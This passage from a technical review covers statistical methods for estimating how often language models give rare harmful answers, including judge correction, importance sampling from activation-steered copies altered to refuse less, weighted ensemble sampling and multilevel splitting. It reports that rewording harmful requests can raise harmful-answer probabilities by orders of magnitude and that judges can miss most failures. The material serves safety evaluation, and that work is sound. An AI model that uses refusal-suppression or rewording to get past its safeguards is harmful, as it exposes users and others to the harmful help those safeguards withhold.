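Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. For rare events, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, estimating $f$ as 0.00102 instead of 0.001 gives a probability of $-10^{-5}$, and estimating it as 0.00098 gives $3\times10^{-5}$. Measuring $f$ to within 2% would require labelling about 2.5 million outputs by hand.

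Corrected rates are sometimes negative in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the hand-labelled data included only three titles that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when $r-f$ is small. It considers an alternative that takes the rate of true cases in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on a large unlabelled sample and on the hand-labelled one. But at $P=10^{-5}$, a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no true cases, so it provides almost no information about $P$.

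### Checking flagged outputs by hand

A more practical remedy is to have a person read every output that the judge flags, which in the example means about 1,010 outputs instead of a million. If the person makes no mistakes, this removes the 1,000 false alarms, and the confirmed fraction of all the outputs is an estimate that averages $rP$. With about ten confirmed cases, the estimate's relative sampling error is still about 32%.

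The person has to be very accurate too. Wrongly confirming 1% of the 1,000 false alarms would add ten cases and double the estimate. Such mistakes are plausible because the judge's false positives are usually borderline, according to Dobi and colleagues.

Reading the flagged outputs doesn't find the cases that the judge misses. With a recall of 0.2, the judge would flag only two of the ten true cases, and the estimate would be a fifth of the true probability. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for a judge that monitored conversations with a commercial AI agent, though this figure counts kinds of failure rather than individual outputs. It also points out that if a judge flags nothing, no reweighting of its output can recover the true rate.

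If we knew the recall $r$, we could solve this by dividing the confirmed rate by $r$. We could also correct the rule of three, so that after $n$ outputs with no flags, the upper limit on $P$ would be $3/(rn)$ instead of $3/n$. For 10,000 outputs and a recall of 0.2, the limit would be 0.0015 instead of 0.0003.

Measuring recall requires a set of true cases collected without using the judge, and people who read random unflagged outputs will almost never find any. If the judge misses five cases in a million outputs, a person who reads 1,000 unflagged ones has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Testers can write examples, but those may be easier for the judge to detect than the ones a model produces.

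Dobi and colleagues' sampling method suggests a partial solution. They choose items for labelling with a probability that increases with a risk score from another model, and weight each item by the inverse of that probability, as in importance sampling. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. People labelling outputs chosen this way could find cases that the judge misclassified but that had high risk scores. A misclassified case with a low risk score would still rarely be selected, and when it was, its large weight could dominate the estimate.

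## Rare harmful answers estimated by sampling from an altered model

If a judge labels answers as harmful or harmless, nobody has to list harmful wordings, but the sample still has to include some harmful answers. To get them, Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model that they alter to refuse less often, and they use importance sampling to correct for the alteration.

In the repeated-sampling test on 313 harmful requests, all five models gave harmful answers to far more requests than they did with one greedy answer per request. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

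| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers per request can also reverse a safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers each.

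These shares don't show how likely each request is to get a harmful answer. A request that gets one with probability 0.5 is practically certain to be counted after 10,000 answers, but one with probability $10^{-4}$ still has a 63% chance. To tell them apart, we need to estimate the probability for each request.

### An altered copy as the proposal

The altered copy has the same parameters as the original model, but software shifts its internal activations by an adjustable amount as it generates text, which makes refusals less likely. Shifting the activations requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models.

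The estimate is the average weight of the copy's answers, where harmless answers have weight zero. The weight of a harmful answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$\frac{p(s\mid x)}{q(s\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(s_t\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{q(s_t\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}$$

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that small differences at each token can multiply into very uneven weights. If the factor is 1.1 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million. If it is 0.9, the weight is less than one billionth.

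Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the weights more even. The first mixes the two models at every token, so that the next-token distribution is $\alpha$ times the original's plus $1-\alpha$ times the altered copy's. Each factor is then at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ the limit is 2 per token, so a 20-token answer can still have a weight of about a million. Mixing also pulls the factors closer to 1, but it makes harmful answers rarer.

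The second adjustment is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every later factor is then 1, so only the opening affects the weight. In the example with factors of 1.1, switching after 20 tokens reduces the weight from 190 million to 6.7. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the model will comply. If it doesn't, the original model may go back to refusing, leaving few harmful answers in the sample.

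### Choosing the settings

The best conceivable proposal, $q^*$, is the original model's distribution restricted to harmful answers. Angell and colleagues look for the strength, mixing share and switching point that bring the proposal $q$ closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(q^*\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s\in A}q^*(s\mid x)\,\ln\frac{q^*(s\mid x)}{q(s\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as $q$ gives less probability to answers that are common under $q^*$. Nobody can sample from $q^*$ directly, so they use the cross-entropy method:

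1. Sample answers to a tenth of the requests, choosing the settings at random for each answer.
2. Keep the harmful answers, and weight each by the ratio of its likelihood under the original model to its likelihood under the proposal that produced it.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute the weighted average log-likelihood of these answers.
4. Pick the combination with the highest average and use it for all requests.

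Step 3 needs no new samples because it only rescores the existing answers. For every model, the chosen settings had a lower mean squared error than any fixed strength Angell and colleagues tried.

However, the answers in step 1 of the search come from altered models, so a kind of harmful answer that these models rarely write has little influence on the choice, even if it is the kind the original model writes most often.

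A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the estimate has a small variance, though Angell and colleagues describe the search as minimizing that variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance depends on the squares of the weights, so rare, huge weights can dominate it. The divergence averages the weights' logarithms, so the huge ones affect it less. The variance can even be infinite when the divergence is finite.

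### Reported savings

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. For the harmful requests, they compared estimates from 1,000 answers by the altered model with reference estimates from 10,000 answers by the original model, and most agreed closely. They also found a nonzero probability for many more requests with 500 answers from the altered model than with 1,000 from the original.

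A second test used harmless requests, with 20 leading questions each for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted as showing the fault if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

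### How good the references are

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the references are noisy for rare answers, which is where the method matters most. With 10,000 plain answers, the relative error is about 100% at a probability of $10^{-4}$. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A single harmful answer gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, whose upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

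The comparison also excludes requests with a reference of zero, which distorts it. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, the reference is zero 90% of the time, and the request is excluded. Otherwise the reference is at least $10^{-4}$, so a perfectly accurate estimate would look at least ten times too low. The comparison therefore can't show whether the method is accurate for such requests.

Some published estimates are far smaller, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. At that rate, plain sampling would produce about one harmful answer in 200 billion. By the rule of three, 10,000 plain answers without a harmful one would only show that the probability is below 0.0003. An estimate that small could be correct, or it could be too low because the altered copy missed the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

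### When the copy words harm differently

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. The proposal produces the event in ways that are unnatural for the original model, and rarely produces it in the natural ones. This could plausibly happen with harmful answers. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer that includes a legal warning near the start. A copy altered to refuse less might leave such warnings out.

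Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability $10^{-4}$. Of these answers, 90% contain a warning and 10% are blunt. The altered copy gives a blunt harmful answer 80% of the time, but a harmful answer with a warning only once in 10,000 answers. For simplicity, assume that harmful answers of the same kind have the same weight.

A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy has a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer with a warning. In that case, the estimate is about $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the true value. Most of the other samples contain one such answer, whose weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 0.0009, about nine times the true value. The average estimate over many samples is correct.

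Although 80% of its answers are harmful, this copy is hardly better than the original model as a source of the harmful answers that matter most. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the relative proportions of those harmful answers differ from their proportions under the original model. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 0.25 and the second is about 8,100. With 1,000 answers, the relative error is 285%, compared with 316% for plain sampling.

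### The sample size required

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the divergence:

$$n\approx e^{D(q^*\|q)}$$

With many fewer samples than this, the estimate is usually too low. The result holds when the logarithm of $q^*/q$ doesn't vary too much among harmful answers.

In plain sampling, $q$ is the original model and the ratio is $1/P(A\mid x)$ for every harmful answer, so the formula gives $n\approx1/P(A\mid x)$, or 10,000 samples at a probability of $10^{-4}$. If a proposal produces harmful answers half the time, in the same relative proportions as the original model, the formula gives 2. Estimates start to become usable at these sample sizes, and higher accuracy takes more samples.

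The divergence adds up over tokens, so the required sample size can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a series of yes/no choices. If "yes" has probability 0.7 under the target distribution and 0.5 under the proposal, the formula gives about 5 samples for 20 choices, 3,700 for 100 and 14 million for 200. Switching back to the original model early can therefore save many samples.

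It also matters if the method is extended, as Angell and colleagues suggest, to models that reason in writing before they answer. The weight would then also have a factor for every token of the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer.

The formula is only a rough guide. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimate converges if and only if nearly all of the event's probability belongs to answers for which $q^*/q$ is much smaller than $n$. In the example with warnings, the exponential of the divergence is about 2,900, but the answers with a warning have 90% of the probability and a ratio of 9,000, so $n$ must be well above 9,000. With 3,000 samples, about three quarters of the estimates would be ten times too low.

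### Why the sample looks fine

Nobody can compute the divergence without knowing $q^*$, so researchers look for warning signs in the weights. A common measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted harmful answers that would be as informative as the actual ones:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, a typical sample of 1,000 contains about 800 blunt harmful answers with equal weights. The effective sample size is therefore about 800, which suggests an error of a few percent, but the estimate is only a tenth of the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that answers missing from the sample can make the true mismatch arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

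Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance is misleading for the same reason. They suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total weight and averaging it over many repeated samples. If the average is below 1%, say, the sample is large enough.

In our example, the sample correctly fails this check. The largest share is only 1/800 in nine samples out of ten, but it is about 99% in the tenth, so the average is about 10%. But finding this out takes about ten samples of 1,000 answers, and plain sampling would produce one harmful answer on average in that many answers. And if only one in a million of the copy's answers had a warning, the average share would be about 0.2% and the sample would wrongly pass. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample themselves.

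### Tests by other researchers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran Angell and colleagues' published code to compare it with their own method. One test estimated the probability that a small model that writes children's stories would produce a toxic continuation of 20 tokens. They used 10,240 samples to choose the settings and 4,096 for the estimate, and repeated the whole procedure 40 times.

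A single run was unreliable, even though the usual diagnostics looked good. The estimates averaged $1.7\times10^{-5}$ with a spread of $3.7\times10^{-5}$, more than twice the average, and about 11% of the runs gave an estimate of zero. Yet on average, 45% of the altered copy's stories were toxic and the effective sample size was 747, which suggests a relative error of about 4%. The average estimate may well be accurate, since the reference of $1.2\times10^{-5}$, from about a million plain samples, rests on only 13 toxic stories and is itself imprecise.

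For another story opening, they chose the settings for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and the average estimate was 3.2% above the reference. When they reused the same samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3, the result was 58% too low, because a proposal built for very toxic stories rarely produces mildly toxic ones. Widening the definition of harm later will therefore require new samples, and probably new settings.

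They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from six categories, using 768 answers to choose the settings and 256 to make the estimate. The table gives averages over five runs for three of the categories. The second column gives the reference value, computed from 10,000 plain answers.

| Category | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, altered copy | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
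| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | −31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | −44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | +129% |

In these three categories, the altered copy gave harmful answers about as rarely as the original model, so each estimate rested on only one to six harmful answers. For hate and harassment, it gave them half as often as the original. Beh and colleagues prove that a proposal that produces the event less often than the original model also has a larger divergence from $q^*$. So in at least some of these runs, the search returned settings that were worse than leaving the model unaltered.

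The small budget is a likely reason, since the 768 answers used to choose the settings probably included few harmful ones. Angell and colleagues chose one combination of settings from about thirty requests and then drew up to 1,000 answers for each request. The rerun shows that the method can fail on a small budget, but it doesn't contradict their results with a larger one.

### Checks down to one in a billion

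Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a given token in a short text. At each position in an ordinary output, the model gives the probability that this token comes next. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many outputs, gives an accurate reference even if the token never appears.

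They sample from a copy of the model that they retrain to make the token more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original's next-token probabilities. This requires no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need harmful answers to choose their settings. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ under GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples typically fall within a factor of 15 of the reference value.

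For texts of 50 tokens and probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples. Even counting those samples, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

The method saved much less computation on more complex events. When three words had to appear in any order, it reduced computation by a factor of 11 at best, including training, and plain sampling needed less computation for the more common of these events. The proposal has to cover every order in which the words can appear. Harmful advice can take many more forms, so the method would probably do worse on it than on single tokens.

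Yang and colleagues also tried a proposal that shifts the model's activations, and chose the shift with a cross-entropy search. On texts of 50 tokens, it was no better than plain sampling. This suggests that such proposals may work poorly for very rare events in longer texts, though it isn't a direct test of Angell and colleagues' method, which used a different search.

### Rewording the request

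A user can also word the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The estimates for different versions of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for two requests, each in its original wording and in the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer.

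| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | $5.0\times10^{-12}$ | 0.0015 |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0014 |
| Second | Phi-4 | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

Noise accounts for some of these gaps, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the tiny estimates for the original wordings may be too low. But plain sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the worst rewording. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

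Some of the rewordings also change the meaning slightly. One request describes a disputed card payment as a way to trick a shop, and its rewording leaves out the trick. Angell and colleagues judge the rewordings generally equivalent, but in cases like this it may be reasonable for a model to treat the two versions differently.

The estimate for one wording of a request can therefore differ greatly from the probability of a harmful answer across wordings. Suppose users choose the original wording of the second request and each of its 25 rewordings equally often, and Llama-3.1-8B responds to all but the worst one as safely as to the original. The overall probability of a harmful answer is then about 0.28/26, or 0.011, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

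### Forecasting the risk of unseen requests

Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of requests for which the probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$. If $n$ new requests come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of requests have a probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that 100 new requests will include at least one of them.

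To test this, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to an evaluation set, used it to estimate $F$, and forecast the worst case in the remaining 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the random split put at least one rewording of almost every one of the 309 original requests in the evaluation set. The test therefore doesn't show that the forecasts would work for new subjects.

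The probabilities in both sets also came from importance sampling with the same altered models. If the estimates are too low by a similar factor in both sets, the forecasts will still match the estimates, although both are wrong.

The method also can't forecast a probability above the highest estimate in the evaluation set. If no request there has an estimate above 0.5, then $F(0.5)=1$, and the forecast chance of exceeding 0.5 is zero for any number of new requests. Jones and colleagues avoided this limit by extrapolating from the highest probabilities they had measured, but most of those were likelihoods of fixed target sentences. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could replace those likelihoods. The extrapolation would then rely on the requests with the highest estimates, and any request whose estimate was far too low would be missing from that group.

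## Rare answers estimated by following promising beginnings

Importance sampling from an altered model can miss the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to write. Other methods sample every token from the original model, so they need no likelihood ratios. They pause partway through the answers, drop some beginnings that seem unlikely to lead to a harmful answer, and duplicate those that seem likely to.

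### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapted weighted ensemble sampling, a method from 1996 for simulating how proteins bind to each other. It works as follows:

1. Start $N$ answers to the same prompt, and give each a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups, using a score meant to show how near each is to the event.
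4. Divide $N$ places among the groups. Liu and colleagues give each group about the same number.
5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its partial answers with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Split the group's total weight equally among the copies.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last stretch of text, which needs no copying afterwards. Then add up the weights of the finished answers that belong to the event.

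Suppose 2% of a model's answers begin by agreeing to a harmful request, and 5% of those go on to give harmful help. Answers that begin with a refusal never give harmful help. The true probability of harmful help is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The table shows a typical run with 1,000 answers and one round of copying, done after the opening.

| Opening | Answers | Total weight | Copies | Weight per copy | Harmful at the end | Contribution |
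|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 20 | 0.02 | 500 | 0.00004 | 25 | 0.001 |
| Refuses | 980 | 0.98 | 500 | 0.00196 | 0 | 0 |

In a sample of 1,000 answers, plain sampling would find one harmful answer on average, with a relative error of 100%. Here the relative error is about 30%, and plain sampling would need about 11,000 answers to match it. The error would be 20% if the 25 harmful answers were independent, but it is higher because they all come from about twenty openings, and the number of such openings also varies from run to run.

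### Why a poor score does no lasting harm on average

Take a partial answer with weight $w$, in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places. Each copy comes from this answer with probability $w/W$ and has weight $W/n$, so the total weight of its copies is on average

$$n\cdot\frac{w}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{n}=w$$

Copying and dropping therefore leave the weight of every beginning unchanged on average, and the original model generates the text that follows, so the estimate is unbiased for any score, including a random one.

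A poor score increases the variance. Suppose the groups depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the opening contains a semicolon, which 2% of openings do. Both groups now lead to harm with probability 0.001, and the 1,000 finished answers contain one harmful answer on average. A harmful answer adds about 0.002 to the estimate if it is in the large group and 0.00004 if it is in the small one. The estimate still averages 0.001, but its relative error is about 140%, worse than plain sampling. With twenty groups, a group with 98% of the weight would get only 50 copies, and if all the harmful answers came from that group, the relative error would be about 440%.

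Liu and colleagues derive how much variance each round of copying adds. Let $\psi$ be the chance that a given beginning ends in the event. The added variance is

$$\sum_b\frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,\mathrm{Var}_b(\psi)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_b(\psi)$ is the weighted variance of $\psi$ within group $b$. It is zero if all beginnings in a group have the same chance. The score therefore doesn't have to estimate that chance, but it should put beginnings with similar chances together.

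### Tests on two models

The judge's rating of a short beginning measures the harm already written, but does little to predict where the text will lead. Liu and colleagues therefore clustered early beginnings by the model's internal activations and switched to the judge's score at a later checkpoint.

They tested several versions on the same toxic-story task they had used to rerun Angell and colleagues' method, with the same number of samples, number of runs and reference probability ($1.2\times10^{-5}$). The gain in the table is how many plain samples it takes to match the accuracy of one sample from the method.

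| Grouping | Toxic share of finished stories | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 97.3% | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.38 |
| Activations at the latest token (layer 3), then score | 54.0% | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 1.01 |
| Activations averaged over tokens (layer 4), then score | 76.7% | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 2.16 |

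Using the judge's score throughout made nearly all the finished stories toxic, but the estimates were less accurate than those from plain sampling. This is probably because most of these stories came from a few beginnings, so the estimate depended on which beginnings survived. The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was still about one and a half times their average. Its true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because it was the best of several versions. By the same formula, the altered copy has a gain of about 0.6.

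On Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimate from five runs of 1,024 samples each was off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment, and 26% for illegal goods. All three errors were smaller than those from the altered copy. But by the formula for relative error, the average of five plain-sampling runs of the same size would typically be off by 9%, 7% and 28%. These events are common enough for plain sampling, and the test doesn't show an improvement over it.

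The finished answers can still be used if the definition of harm changes, because their weights refer to the original model and not to a particular event. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling, the three versions that used activations were off by 1% to 2%, compared with 58% for the altered copy.

### Learned scores

An earlier method, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), learns the score by training a "twist function" to approximate $\psi$ after each token. In the simplest version, the original model extends every partial answer by one token. The method then weights each answer by the ratio of its new score to its previous one, and copies answers in proportion to these weights. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the new score. The estimate is the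 product of the average weights from all the steps. Each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so errors in the scores cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased.

Zhao and colleagues also used a small story model, and counted a story as toxic if a classifier was more than 99% sure it was. Finding such a story by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Copying with learned scores eventually gave accurate estimates. Letting the scores also change how the model chose each token required far fewer samples. But that is importance sampling from an altered distribution, and adding copying to it made no noticeable difference.

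The researchers also developed a check that can reveal missing kinds of answer. Because the logarithm is concave, the average logarithm of an unbiased estimate is at most the logarithm of the true probability. If the researchers have one toxic story drawn from the original model, they can repeat the procedure while forcing it to keep that story, and the average logarithm is then at least the logarithm of the true probability. A small gap between the two averages shows that the estimates are reliable. However, such a story is hard to get when the event is very rare.

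Learning the scores can also fail on a small budget. When Liu and colleagues ran this method on Llama-3.1-8B for illegal goods, all five runs gave an estimate of zero.

### Splitting over levels

Weighted ensemble sampling makes copies at chosen points in the text. Multilevel splitting makes them at increasing values of a score $r$, and writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_m$, where passing $L_m$ is the event,

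$$P(r\ge L_m)=P(r\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{m}P(r\ge L_k\mid r\ge L_{k-1})$$

The method splits a probability of $10^{-6}$ into six factors of 0.1. It keeps the top tenth of a sample, makes modified copies of that tenth, each of which must still pass the threshold, and repeats the process with the new set.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompts, using greedy decoding so that each prompt has one response. The score is the response's length or how repetitive it is. If three levels each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30 of the last 100 pass the final threshold, the estimate is $0.1^3\times0.3$, or 0.0003. The researchers tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some estimates took only 200 responses.

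The method needs no access to a model's internals, but the prompts are random strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results can be used to compare models under a fixed test distribution, but not to estimate how often real users would see such responses.

### Markov chains of rewritten stories

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (ICML, 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues rewrote complete answers instead of copying partial ones. They studied 100-token continuations of one prompt, written by a story model with eight million parameters. They asked how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, according to an index that increases with letters per word and words per sentence. They also asked how often it writes stories with an extremely high or low likelihood.

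To find hard-to-read stories, they sample from a tilted distribution, which multiplies the likelihood of each story $s$ by $e^{b\,\phi(s)}$ and rescales. Here $\phi$ is the readability index and $b$ sets the strength of the tilt. They sample from it with a Markov chain, in which each story is a revision of the previous one:

1. Cut the current story at a random point.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
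3. Accept the new story with probability $\min(1,\,e^{b(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})})$. Otherwise keep the old one.

With $b=1$, the chain always accepts a story with a higher index, and accepts one whose index is lower by 1 with probability 0.37.

To recover the original probabilities, they pool the stories from chains with different tilts and add some plain samples. If a share $a_k$ of the stories comes from tilt $b_k$, a story's importance weight is

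$$\frac{1}{\sum_k a_k\,e^{b_k\phi(s)}/Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the constant that makes the $k$-th tilted distribution sum to one. The likelihood of the story cancels, so the method can work without token probabilities when $\phi$ itself does not require them. The constants are unknown, but each is an average that the same weights can estimate, which gives a set of equations to solve together.

With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the chains reached stories whose estimated frequencies were orders of magnitude lower than those of any story in the plain sample. In the tails, the 96% confidence intervals were also much narrower relative to the estimates. But doubling the chains' length changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

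The chains also exposed a weakness in the definition of the event. Many stories with an extreme index contained nonsense, such as a name followed by "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the index treats as one very long word. The estimated probability of a "hard to read" story therefore includes repetitive nonsense as well as sophisticated prose.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Choosing among these methods requires test events with known probabilities and a way to penalize errors. Squared error is a bad penalty. If the true probability is $P$, an estimate of zero has a squared error of $P^2$, while an estimate of $3P$ has $4P^2$. Any estimate more than twice the true value therefore scores worse than zero, even though an estimate of zero wrongly implies that the event is impossible. The rarest events also have almost no effect on the average over several events. A 1% relative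 error at $P=10^{-5}$ has a squared error of $10^{-14}$, while an estimate of zero at $P=10^{-9}$ has only $10^{-18}$.

Squared error on a logarithmic scale penalizes a tenfold error equally at every $P$, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. It can also favor estimates that are too low. Suppose the evidence leaves an even chance that $P$ is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The average is about $5\times10^{-6}$, but the estimate with the lowest expected penalty is $10^{-7}$, which is fifty times smaller. This scoring rule is therefore not proper, since a proper rule always gives the best expected score for reporting the average.

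Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper rule that stays finite at zero. The penalty for an estimate $\hat P$ is

$$P^{\alpha-2}\int_{P}^{\hat P}\frac{t-P}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite, and the factor in front makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every $P$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 3 in either direction. With the $\varepsilon$ they used there, $3.5\times10^{-12}$, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 when $P=10^{-9}$. At $\alpha=2$, the penalty is about 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and about 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

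The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of two methods. Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's test, in which a small model rarely outputs a given token on random inputs. They compared their own method, which splits over levels in the model's internal state, with Wu and Hilton's method of recombining parts of that state. With $\alpha=1.5$, level splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With $\alpha=2$, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had ranked it first, but only after adjusting every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

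These "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with $P=10^{-9}$ occurs about four times in that sample, so the relative error of its estimate is about 50%.

Liu and colleagues average the estimates before computing their relative errors, which hides large errors in individual runs. A method that returned zero in 99 runs and $100P$ in one would have no error by this measure, although every run was badly wrong.

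### What a score for harmful meaning needs

Length and readability are convenient because they vary by degree, so there is always a top tenth of answers to copy, but harm is often all or nothing. If a classifier scores 9,999 of 10,000 answers at exactly 0, there is no intermediate level to aim for, and reaching even the first threshold is a rare event. Dorman and colleagues note that such cases require a smoother score that correlates with the property, such as one from a reward model, which is trained to rate answers.

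In weighted ensemble sampling, the substitute score can guide the copying while a separate judge determines which finished answers count. The estimate remains unbiased for the event the judge defines. The score can also be wrong about some kinds of harmful answer. If it treats an opening legal warning as a refusal, harmful answers that begin with a warning will get few copies, each with a large weight, and the estimates will vary widely between runs.

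No score can help if the beginnings don't differ in risk. Suppose a set of instructions is harmless unless its last line gives a particular quantity, and the model writes that quantity with probability 0.001 whatever came before. A thousand finished answers will contain one harmful answer on average, however the method assigns the copies, and the relative error will be at least 100%, as with plain sampling.

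More often, the beginnings will differ in ways that are hard to detect. One could complete each beginning several times and judge the results, but if even the riskiest beginnings have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to harm, nearly every beginning would score zero. The model's activations may contain earlier signs of harm, as they seem to in the toxic stories, but those continuations were only 20 tokens long. In a long answer, the harmful part may come hundreds of tokens after the method has to choose which beginnings to keep.

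## Guaranteed lower bounds from adding up harmful continuations

Sampling methods can be right on average and still give single estimates that are far too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up their exact likelihoods. If the judge makes no mistakes, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, no matter how many harmful answers the search misses. Summing over a list of paraphrases also gives a lower bound, but this search finds the strings itself and can count a harmful beginning without writing out its endings.

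### The tree of continuations

A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each node is the text written so far. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. A path ends at the end marker or at the length limit, which was 128 tokens in these experiments.

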